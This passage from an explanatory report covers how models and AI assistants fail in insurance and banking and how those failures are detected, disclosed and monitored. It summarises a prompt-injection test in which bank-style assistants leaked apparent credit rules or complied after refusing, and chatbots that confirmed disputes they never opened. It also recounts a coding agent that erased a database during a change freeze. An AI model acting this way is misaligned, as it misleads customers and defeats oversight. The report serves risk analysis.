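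The SEC found in January that the unauthorised changes left some clients' funds and accounts more than $400 million better off and others about $165 million worse off. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million. The changes produced a net gain across the firm, so an executive who looked only at total profit would have seen no sign of a problem. Comparing the models' forecasts with one another would have been more revealing, since a supposedly original model whose forecasts track an existing model's almost perfectly needs an explanation.

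### A sepsis model in an unfamiliar hospital

A model can also fail on its first day in a new setting, even if neither the model nor outside conditions have changed. Insurers and lenders take this risk whenever they buy a model that a supplier built with data from other firms' customers. The best-known test of this problem comes from hospitals.

Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic medical records, offered hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

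Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to investigate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

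Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection is fair for the missed cases and false alarms, which depend on where a hospital sets the threshold. It doesn't explain the low AUC, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

Some of the gap probably comes from the test. Epic had developed its model with a definition of sepsis based partly on billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. The study also counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. A model scores much lower on such a test if it mainly detects that doctors have already become suspicious and ordered treatment. So the fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 reflects both a new hospital and a stricter definition of success, and a buyer should ask about both.

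These results describe the original model. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but a small hospital may have too few sepsis cases for it. At Michigan's rate, 2,000 stays would include only 140 cases, and the hospital would have to set some of those aside to test whether the training worked.

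### What each kind of check can catch

Input checks compare incoming data with what the model should receive. The simplest reject impossible values, such as a negative income, and others raise an alarm if too many fields are empty or the PSI jumps. They work within minutes and don't require outcome data. But they can easily miss an error like Equifax's, because a wrong value, such as five credit applications in a month, can still be a possible one. To catch the error, Equifax would have had to independently recalculate some attributes from the original file, or check that the age of a person's oldest account went up by one day each day.

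Version control records every change to a system, who made it and when. Change control also requires someone other than the person who made a change to test and approve it before it goes into use. Both have to cover everything that affects the system's results. A firm that tracks its code but lets staff edit the settings in a separate database has the same gap that Two Sigma had.

A firm can detect such changes by calculating a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for the approved model and its settings. If the live version's hash differs the next morning, someone has changed the model or its settings. A matching hash proves only that the live version is the one the firm approved. Wu allegedly misrepresented what the models did, so an approver who relied on the developer's description could have approved a bad model. This is one reason to have models validated independently.

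Outcome checks, which compare predictions with what happened, are the only direct test of whether a model is still accurate, and they can reveal errors whatever the cause. But they are slow, and a lender can run them only on the loans it made. Reviewers can get an earlier indication of errors by re-examining a random sample of decisions.

| Case | Input checks | Version and change control | Outcome checks |
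|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Catch it only by recalculating attributes | Catch it if testers compare old and new scores | Far too slow for a three-week error |
| Zillow | May show that the market has changed | Catch overlays if managers have to log them | Catch the losses, but after thousands of purchases |
| Two Sigma | Miss it, because the market data were normal | Catch it if they cover the models' settings | Can mislead, because total profit rose |
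| Epic's sepsis model | May show that patients differ from those in the training data | Miss it, because nobody changed the model | Catch it once a hospital compares alerts with diagnoses |

A firm's records also determine how well it can repair the harm from a fault. Equifax could estimate whom it had harmed because it could recalculate the affected scores with the corrected code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses that analysis to define who can claim a share of the $100 million. A lender that overwrites its old models and doesn't keep the data behind each decision may fix the same kind of fault quickly but never be able to tell which customers it wrongly refused.

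## Language models that answer customers and assist staff

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a bank that doesn't keep its assistant's conversations can't establish later what a particular customer read. Equifax, by contrast, could recalculate its wrong credit scores because the same inputs always produce the same score.

Many chatbots are rule-based and don't use a language model. They follow a menu or look for keywords and return a reply that someone wrote in advance. That reply can be useless or out of date, but a rule-based chatbot can't make up a new policy the way a language model can.

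### From a question to an answer

Suppose the daughter of the 82-year-old woman with the broken hip asks the insurer's assistant how long the plan will pay for the nursing facility.

The assistant first retrieves relevant text. The insurer has already cut its plan documents into short passages, and software has turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. The software converts the daughter's question in the same way and picks the passages with the closest numbers. But these passages may not apply to her mother, since last year's rules on nursing care will be almost as close a match as this year's. The insurer can prevent much of this mismatch with a fixed rule that limits the search to the mother's own plan and year.

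The language model then writes an answer from the question and the passages. It may add a term that appears in none of them, such as a made-up deadline for appeals. If the text is too long for the model, the software may cut off the end without warning, which can remove an exclusion. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a classification of failures in AI systems, lists both this silent cut-off and out-of-date documents as faults in the software around the model, which a better model wouldn't necessarily fix.

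Next, a rule or another model determines whether a person should take over. If the daughter writes that the insurer has stopped paying and her mother still can't manage the stairs, she is describing grounds for an appeal without using the word. If the assistant replies with the plan's general rules, she may run out of time to appeal.

Some assistants can also act on an account, for example by opening a dispute or moving money. The model writes a command, and ordinary software carries it out. A valid command can still do something nobody wanted, such as cancel all of a customer's regular payments when he asked to cancel only one. The model can also write that it has opened a dispute without ever issuing the command.

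Small error rates add up across these steps. If retrieval works in 95% of conversations, the answer is faithful to the text in 97% and the hand-over decision is right in 98%, all three go right in only about 90%, assuming the errors are independent.

The best-known case of a chatbot inventing a policy term comes from an airline. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. It replied that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable. The reasoning would apply equally to a wrong reply that an employee had written in advance, so whether the chatbot was a language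 model matters little for liability.

### Complaints about early bank chatbots

The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* took a similar view of liability in 2023, warning that firms could break consumer finance law through their chatbots. The ten largest US commercial banks all had chatbots by then, and about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The report is now mainly of historical interest because much of the industry was still using simple rule-based systems at the time.

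Most of the complaints it quotes describe customers who should have been passed to a person but weren't. A credit card customer whose payment was due that day got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Someone who disputed a debt kept being told to log in to an account they didn't have. PBS reports that the bureau also found that older customers and people whose main language wasn't English could get stuck in such loops.

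Another customer was told in a chat that the bank would open a dispute and provide a temporary credit within 48 hours, but it did neither. In a second chat, the customer was told that nobody had opened the dispute and was promised the same things, again without result. The customer wrote of chat "agents", some of whom may have been people, although this looks like an assistant confirming an action it never took. The CFPB discusses chatbots together with employees who follow rigid scripts.

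The complaints show that customers pay for these failures, but not how often they happen. The report cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per conversation compared with a human agent. If the late fee was $30, that customer lost about as much as the bank saved on 43 conversations.

A modern language model should recognise a dispute however the customer words it, which a keyword system can't do. But if the bank hasn't connected the model to the system that opens disputes, the main difference may be that its false confirmations are more convincing.

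### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

According to TechTarget's *3 enterprise AI horror stories for CISOs from 2025* (2025), Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest bank, introduced an AI "voice bot" in June 2025. The bot sorts incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). In July the bank announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them in roles that the bot would replace. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank told the Finance Sector Union the technology was reducing calls to bank staff.

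The Finance Sector Union disagreed. Its statement, *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, describes rising call volumes, managers offering overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the 45 cuts. It told the technology magazine Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the staff choose whether to stay, move to another job at the bank or take redundancy. It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review. The bank has therefore admitted the staffing mistake, but the details about overtime and team leaders come from the union.

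The bank had expected the bot to cut 2,000 calls a week, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). That is about 44 calls a week for each of the 45 jobs, so each call would have had to take about 51 minutes to fill a 38-hour week. Even if the bot had met the bank's target, the drop in calls would hardly have justified the cuts unless the bot also saved a lot of other work.

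The rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot was failing, since calls might have risen faster without it. But a bot can also create work while appearing to save it. Suppose a bot ends 2,000 calls in a week without involving staff. A dashboard would show 2,000 calls saved. If 1,200 of those people call back and reach an employee because they didn't get an answer, the bot has saved only 800. A bank can detect this by counting how many people call back within a few days.

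Nobody has shown that this happened at Commonwealth Bank. The bank's admission was about staffing, not the quality of the bot's answers, and it doesn't establish that the bot was a language model. The case is better evidence of a bank acting on a poor measure of success. Consumer Reports argues that this is common, because firms' internal targets often reward AI adoption and cost cutting over measurable benefits to customers.

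### A test of 24 models

Some people also try to misuse assistants. In *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable*, Leal (2026) describes automated attacks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. The attacks used prompt injection, which means writing a message that gets a model to ignore its instructions. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 1% to over 64%.

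Some models revealed what appeared to be internal rules for judging creditworthiness. Others refused a request and then gave the information anyway. A bank that monitored its assistant by counting refusals would record those replies as successes.

The title is somewhat misleading, because Leal set up the models as bank assistants for the test, and no bank was using them. A bank might add filters or keep confidential material out of the assistant's reach. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, the results for each model or the criteria for a successful attack. Leal works for an outsourcing provider, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test.

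It is also unclear whether the credit rules were real. If the assistant had no such rules in its instructions or documents, the model must have invented them. Invented rules could mislead a customer but wouldn't help a fraudster.

A 1% attack success rate is still not reassuring when an assistant holds confidential information. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate is much less informative about ordinary customers, who aren't trying to break the assistant and may get wrong answers for other reasons.

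### Agents with access to accounts

In October 2026, major US banks were finding AI agents they had never approved in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which relays a report by Axios. In many cases, the customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords.

An AI agent with a customer's password can look like the customer, which creates a problem for fraud screening. Speakers at an industry conference warned that banks had built their defences for humans, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A fraud model trained on human behaviour might freeze a customer's account when the agent is doing what the customer asked. If the bank loosens the model to let agents through, it may also let through thieves' software.

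Big banks let outside AI agents view accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). JPMorgan Chase blocked agents that use customers' logins, and PNC restricted payments by unauthorised agents, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired.

Other banks have put the risk on the customer. Citibank now treats an AI agent's transactions as approved by the customer. Wells Fargo went further in terms that took effect on 24 November (also reported in PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). Its customers are liable even if the agent misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise. The bank accepts no duty to check whether the customer authorised what the agent does.

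Wells Fargo's argument is reasonable, since the bank didn't choose the agent and can't see what the customer asked it to do. But the customer can't inspect the agent's workings either, and the developer may be at fault. Unlike Air Canada, which had to answer for its own chatbot, a Wells Fargo customer may have to answer for software that another company built. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants developers to bear responsibility for transaction errors.

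The broker Robinhood has a more practical safeguard. According to American Banker, the company keeps the money an agent can use in a separate account, sets limits and provides a switch to turn the agent off. The customer still bears the risk, but if the agent can spend only the $500 in a separate account, for example, it can't lose the rest of the customer's savings.

Few public cases yet show an agent losing a bank customer's money. The reports from autumn 2026 mainly document access and new contract terms, and the misdirected payment described in The Korea Daily is hypothetical. The consultancy Deloitte warns that a bank's own agents, if badly configured, could alter documents or get stuck in endless loops.

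In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit erased a customer's database during a freeze that should have prevented any changes, according to TechTarget. The customer recovered the data. A bank may find it harder to recover a payment, so when an agent must not act, the bank should remove its permission to do so rather than rely on an instruction.

### When an employee reads the answer

Banks also give language models to their staff, who can in principle catch mistakes before they reach a customer. But warning employees that the model may be wrong forces them to review every output, which makes it doubtful whether the tool saves any work, according to *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (Flanagan, Das and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at the US bank BNY and Carnegie Mellon University.

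Suppose an assistant drafts a reply in one minute that would have taken an employee ten. If checking the draft against the policy takes eight minutes, the employee saves one minute by checking it and nine by skipping the check. A manager who rewards speed will therefore encourage automation bias, much as an insurer does when it rates medical directors on how quickly they clear claims. Linking each statement to the exact passage behind it would help by making the check much faster.

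### Testing the answers

The simplest test is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A bank can run it before launch and whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the documents. It should also run the test at regular intervals, because the model's supplier may change the model without notice. Bajaj cites the example of developers who reported changes in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023, about a week after the changes began, although OpenAI had announced no update.

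The test set has to be large. Bajaj proposes a limit of five failures per 1,000 requests for an assistant that serves customers and one per 1,000 for a system that decides on credit, with serious failures counting for more. Even if every failure counts equally, the assistant has to answer about 600 questions without a mistake before the bank can be 95% confident that it meets its limit. The credit system has to handle about 3,000 requests without a mistake.

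These figures hold only if the test questions resemble the ones customers ask. Test writers tend to ask one clear question at a time, while customers leave out important facts or ask about two things at once. A random sample of past conversations makes a better test, though someone has to write the correct answers.

Another method is to split an answer into separate claims and check whether the retrieved text supports each one. This doesn't require a list of correct answers, so a bank can use it on live conversations. It would have caught Air Canada's invented discount if the software had compared the reply with the actual policy. But it assumes that the assistant retrieved the right text:

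| Fault | Fixed questions | Check against the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Answer uses last year's policy | Catch it if a question covers a rule that has changed | Misses it, because the old text supports the answer |
| Answer includes an invented deadline | Catch it if a question covers deadlines | Catches it |
| Answer is true but omits an exclusion | Catch it if the correct answer mentions the exclusion | Misses it, because every claim has support |
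| Assistant fails to pass on a complaint | Catch it if the set includes complaints | Misses it |

Hand-overs from the assistant to a person should be measured separately. Flanagan and colleagues suggest "escalation recall", the share of conversations needing a person that reach one. Suppose 100 of 5,000 conversations need a person, and the assistant transfers 400, including 60 of those 100. Escalation recall is 60%, and 40 customers didn't get the help they needed, even though the assistant transferred 8% of conversations and only 2% needed a person.

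### How an automated grader can fail

People can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations a month, so firms use a second language model to grade the first. The grader gets the question, the answer and usually a set of criteria or the source text, and decides whether the answer passes. It can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it checks. Without the right policy, for example, it may pass an answer because the answer sounds plausible.

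A grader can also give a steady score while the answers get worse. In this invented example, a bank updates its assistant, and the new version makes more mistakes that are hard to spot:

| Per 1,000 answers | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong answers the grader catches | 30 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Correct answers it fails by mistake (2%) | 19 | 18 |
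| Failure rate on the dashboard | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The number of wrong answers has doubled, but the dashboard shows a slight improvement. Even before the update, the reported rate was close to the true 5% only because the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

The bank can correct for this if it knows how reliable the grader is. If R is the reported failure rate, c the share of wrong answers the grader catches and w the share of correct answers it wrongly fails, then

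true error rate = (R − w) / (c − w)

Before the update, this gives (0.049 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 5%. After the update, it gives (0.048 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02), or 10%. A bank that kept using the old 60% for c would get 4.8% and still miss the problem, so it has to remeasure c and w after every change to either model.

Bajaj calls this evaluation blindness, meaning that the system is failing while every measurement in use stays within its normal range. The paper distinguishes cases where a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it from cases where no available signal would reveal the fault. The bank in the example has the first kind of problem, because experts could have found the extra errors by reading a sample of answers.

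The paper's evidence is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract refers to 50 real-world incidents, but 14 of them are synthetic cases that Bajaj built from anonymised patterns of failure at companies. Bajaj counts silent failures only among the 36 public incidents, where 19 (53%) were found only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. That 53% is not an estimate for AI failures in general, because such a list can't include silent failures that nobody noticed and rarely includes minor faults that engineers fixed within an hour.

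The public incidents also include the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software, not AI. All five evaluation failures in the list were silent, but that follows from how the paper defines them. The paper lists gaming automated graders as one way evaluation can fail but doesn't test any grader, so it supports the mechanism without showing how common it is.

The paper makes an arithmetic error in a worked example. A credit assistant has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, and the paper reports that this uses up 50% of the permitted failures. The paper's formula gives 5%. The example also labels the system as being in "warning", a status the paper elsewhere reserves for 80% or more. A firm that copied the example into its dashboard would get a false alarm.

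Flanagan and colleagues recommend using automated graders for breadth and experts for depth. They offer no measurements, but they point out that experts can fail too, for example by scoring answers generously to get a project approved. They suggest rotating the experts and not telling them whose work they are scoring.

The experts' sample should include answers that the grader passed. If they read only the ones it failed, they will find its false alarms but none of the errors it missed. When wrong answers are rare, even a random sample of passed answers may contain too few errors to measure c. The bank can then plant wrong answers, as an insurer can plant test cases for its medical reviewers, and count how many the grader catches. The result is more realistic if the planted answers come from mistakes the assistant has made than if they are invented and obviously false.

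## How failures have come to light

Outsiders exposed most of the known failures in insurance and finance, often years after they began. A bank can find a fault within weeks by regularly reading a sample of its assistant's answers, but few of the known failures came to light that way.

The table covers 13 proven or alleged failures, with the longest known delays first. It leaves out the Apple Card and Upstart, where investigators did not find that anyone had broken the law.

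| Case | Fault began | Became public | Who brought it to light | What the firm knew before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx reviews | 2014 or earlier | March 2023 | Former staff, through ProPublica | Its scorecards tracked how fast doctors cleared cases |
| Earnest's lending model (alleged) | Before September 2017 | July 2025 | State attorney general | Had not tested for unequal effects, the state says |
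| Starling's sanctions filter | July 2017 | 2024 | The bank found it; the regulator published it | The regulator had warned it in March 2021 |
| Care management algorithm | 2013 or earlier | 2019 | Outside researchers | No sign that the maker knew |
| Two Sigma's unprotected models | March 2019 or earlier | January 2025 | Staff found it; the SEC published it | Staff had recognised the weakness by March 2019 |
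| UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict (alleged) | July 2019 (first use) | By November 2023 | Patients' lawsuit and reporters | Its denial rates had risen sharply by 2022 |
| Bank of America's fraud filter | September 2020 | By 2022 | Customers and regulators | The filter had contradicted 11,000 of its own investigations |
| Equifax's wrong scores | March 2022 | May 2022 | Equifax found it; the trade press reported it | Had known since March |
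| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | June 2025 | By August 2025 | Staff and their union | Unclear |
| Zillow's home purchases | 2021 | November 2021 | Zillow | Managers had raised the model's offers, shareholders allege |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | January 2026 | January 2026 | Doctors and hospitals | CMS knew that Ohio's software was unfinished |
| TransUnion's terrorist alerts | February 2011 or earlier | After February 2011 | A customer's lawsuit | Unclear |
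| State Farm's claims screening (alleged) | Unclear | December 2022 | Customers' lawsuit | Unclear |

Zillow was the only company in the 13 cases to announce its own failure. Equifax could count as a second, since it told lenders about the error before the trade press reported it, but it didn't acknowledge the wrong scores publicly until August 2022. Starling and Two Sigma also found their faults themselves, but the public learned of them from regulators.

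Larger studies find even less disclosure. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 publicly recorded AI incidents to US-listed companies and searched each company's filings for the following year. Companies disclosed four of the incidents (1.3%) specifically and only seven in any substantive way, including Zillow's write-down of about $304 million. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 1,901 incidents and found that companies had reported 1.7% of them. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examined company annual reports and found only five passages describing AI-caused incidents that had already happened.

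The companies may not have broken the law. US securities rules require them to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and a large insurer could wrongly deny thousands of claims with little effect on its profits, or might even increase them.

The 13 cases are also a skewed sample, because a fault that a firm catches early rarely becomes public. Suppose firms find 95 of every 100 faults within a month and tell nobody, while the other five last for years and end up in court. A list of public cases would then contain only those five. So the table can't show how often firms catch their own mistakes, or how long a typical fault lasts.

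### Why the people affected rarely notice

Someone who is refused a loan or a nursing home stay sees only one decision, which may look reasonable on its own. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. An observer would need about 150 randomly chosen requests from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large. A large hospital might have that many.

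Two of the complaints about unequal treatment arose because customers happened to have someone to compare themselves with. The Apple Card customer could compare his credit limit with his wife's, and one State Farm customer had a white neighbour whose roof was damaged in the same storm. But a single comparison can mislead, as the Apple Card inquiry showed.

People also often don't know whether software was involved. Three of the six plaintiffs who sued over PxDx turned out to have claims that it never reviewed. It is probably more common for people not to realize that software was involved. An applicant who doesn't know that a model scored her application may blame her credit history, and if she complains, she won't mention the model.

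Firms depend on people to report what their monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. The paper warns that when harm is spread thinly, a firm may be able to detect it only through reports from the people affected. In lending and insurance, these people are often the least able to see the pattern of harm.

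### What each route can reveal

Appeals correct individual decisions, and none of the 13 failures came to light through appeals alone. An appeal got Cigna to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test, but only former employees and internal documents revealed how its doctors had handled 300,000 other claims.

Lawsuits can force a firm to hand over documents, but the process is slow and the public may never see them. Cigna gave plaintiffs nearly 2.1 million pages, and State Farm obtained a protective order. The legal claim also limits what plaintiffs can ask for, which is why UnitedHealth did not have to produce nH Predict's source code.

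A public-records request can make documents public, but only those held by the government. EFF requested the WISeR records on 29 January 2026, when the trade press was already reporting early problems. CMS acknowledged the request in mid-February. On 24 March it still listed its expected response date as "Undetermined", and EFF sued the next day. A private insurer using the same software for its own plans would not have to answer such a request.

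Regulators and inspectors can demand the same figures from many firms and compare them, as the HHS inspector general did with 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. But the public may wait a long time for the results. Starling's filter was faulty from 2017 until early 2023, and the FCA didn't publish its findings until 2024. The public learned of Earnest's scoring nearly eight years after the company stopped using the variable.

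Researchers are better placed to explain the cause of a failure, if they can get the data. Obermeyer and colleagues could separate cost from illness because they had both the algorithm's scores and the patients' health records. Few outsiders have comparable data from a lender or an insurer.

A firm can see all its own decisions, so it could in principle find faults the fastest, but in practice its speed depends on the kind of fault. In the public incidents that Bajaj collected, the median time to detect a failure was two hours for computing infrastructure and 720 hours (30 days) for the evaluation system. These medians come from only four and five incidents, but the difference is plausible because wrong answers, unlike outages, usually don't set off alarms.

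### Published prior authorization figures

A 2024 US federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers, Medicaid plans and insurers on the federal marketplace for individual coverage to publish yearly figures on prior authorization. These figures could reveal patterns that individual patients cannot see. They include the percentages of requests approved and denied, the percentage of standard (non-urgent) requests approved after an appeal, and average and median response times. The first set, for 2025, was due by 31 March 2026.

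KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from 14 large insurers:

| Type of plan | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | 1 day |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | 1 day |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% | 0.9 days |

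Within Medicare Advantage, denial rates ranged from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth. The difference is worth investigating, but the data don't show its cause, because insurers don't have to report denials by service or the reasons for them.

Without that breakdown, the overall denial rate would hide a failure like the one alleged at UnitedHealth. The company's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from about 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. If those requests made up 2% of the total, the rise would have added only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. The inspector general reported that insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, while KFF had earlier put the denial rate for all Medicare Advantage services at less than 8%.

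Insurers can also publish percentages without the number of requests behind them. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none. The overturn rates in the table also aren't directly comparable. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and being overruled hurts the plan's quality rating. Insurers may therefore grant appeals they would reject in other markets.

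The data don't cover several of the systems in the first table. The rule doesn't apply to traditional Medicare, where WISeR operates, or to self-funded employer plans. It also excludes claims denied after treatment, the only kind PxDx handles. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* uses separate federal data on such claims, but only for marketplace plans. The PxDx plaintiffs had employer coverage, so neither dataset would include their denials.

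Some states already collect more useful figures. For the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *2025 Health plan prior authorization data report* (2026), insurers must list the ten service codes with the highest share of requests denied and then approved on appeal, along with the number of requests. An unusual rise in one code would be much easier to spot in these lists than in a national average. Massachusetts demanded figures by type of service in 2025 and then banned prior authorization for several services, including some that insurers nearly always approved.

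CMS is running a voluntary pilot to collect service-level data from Medicare Advantage insurers and plans to require reporting from 2027, but KFF expects the data to take several years to appear. A separate proposed federal rule would make insurers publish the number of requests, but not broken down by service. Neither set of data would show which decisions involved AI. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

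### Complaint and incident databases

The CFPB has long published complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies. It sorts them by company, product and type of problem, but has no category for decisions made by a model. The records are most useful when the harm is obvious to the customer. Bank of America's filter wrongly rejected 188,000 reports. If one in 1,000 affected people had complained, there would have been 188 similar complaints about one product. Equifax's error may have given thousands of people worse loan terms, but at the same rate it would have produced only a few complaints, from people who had no reason to suspect their score.

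Two public databases are dedicated to AI failures, and both depend mainly on the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what to include. Of 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named people. The OECD runs a larger monitor, in which language models sort clusters of news articles. It may count one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart. The monitor held 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. The AI Incident Database had 1,597 records by 27 July 2026, according to Chincholikar and Chawla.

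Incident counts for health insurance and finance are hard to find, but they are probably low. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of Chincholikar and Chawla's 307 incidents, and General Motors' self-driving car business for another 12. That leaves at most 57 for all other US-listed companies, including every bank and insurer. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, 2025) searched several databases in December 2024 and couldn't find a number of algorithmic trading failures that news outlets or regulators had reported.

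Incident databases may contain few AI failures at banks and insurers even if many occur. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a failure and a database: someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up and judged to be within the database's scope. If half the remaining failures passed each filter, fewer than two in 100 would enter the database. They give the example of a credit model that penalises people in certain postcodes, which would probably be missed if the lender replaced the model without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

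Rising counts are also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But AI use also grew, and press interest may have grown too. New entries can also describe old events, as Atherton (2026) points out in *AI Incident Roundup*. The databases are good for finding examples to study, but a regulator could not use them to tell whether lending models are getting safer.

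### Duties to report incidents

US insurers and banks had no general duty to report AI failures as of May 2026. Listed companies must disclose serious cyberattacks, but Chincholikar and Chawla found no equivalent requirement for AI. California and New York have passed incident-reporting laws, but these apply only to developers of the most advanced models and mainly cover catastrophic events.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. High-risk systems include those that score people's credit or set prices for life and health insurance. According to Leaseurope, the credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

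The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit what financial firms must report under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, because they already report major IT incidents under another EU law, DORA. Only large-scale, significant breaches would count. One of the draft's examples is a model that uses postcodes and so rejects loan applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

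The European Commission had expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The EU has since agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest, so the duty will probably have little effect on lenders before then.

Even in full force, this duty would have revealed few of the 13 failures. Bank of America's filter screened for fraud, PxDx was a fixed rule, and Equifax's error raised some scores and lowered others without singling out a group. Earnest's use of college default rates comes closest to the Commission's example. But the 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had never tested for unequal effects. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to test, since firms can't report problems they haven't found.

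Supporters of mandatory reporting point to other industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that US mines had fewer injuries after the law required their operators to report safety records to investors. Gupta and colleagues favour aviation's approach, in which pilots can usually report near misses without being punished. Reporting could be especially useful where many firms buy the same model, because once one firm reported a failure, a regulator could warn the others.

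The main objection to disclosure is that it can itself cause harm. Gupta and colleagues explain that firms and regulators keep trading failures confidential to avoid unsettling markets, exposing trade secrets or helping rivals exploit a weakness. They propose a database that only regulators contribute to, with percentages instead of trading volumes and no dates. Omitting dates would protect firms but prevent anyone from measuring how long a fault lasted. The researchers tested their design on 2,999 invented incidents, so it is not yet clear what real reports would reveal.

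It is also hard to decide what to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. Bank of America's filter could count as one incident or as 188,000. A low reporting threshold could overwhelm regulators with minor reports, which the Commission wants to avoid, while a high one would miss small harms to many people. Compulsory disclosure can also become a formality. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research showing that, after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed.

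The case for secrecy is much weaker for insurance denials and consumer loans than for trading. A report that an insurer wrongly ended nursing care is unlikely to cause a market panic, and regulators could remove patients' details before publishing it. However, reports under the EU's duty go to the authorities and don't have to be published, so a borrower refused by a faulty model might still never learn of the fault.

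## Monitoring that would catch failures sooner

A firm needs monitoring to find its own faults before outsiders do. This means continuously measuring a system's inputs, outputs and outcomes while it is in use. An insurer's AI-assisted denials are a good example to design monitoring for, because the software, the doctors, the letters and the appeals can each fail while the others work normally.

### Designing it for an insurer's denials

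Suppose an insurer's software scores each prior authorization request and immediately approves the clearest ones. The rest go to a nurse, and any the nurse can't approve go to a doctor, who is the only one who can deny care.

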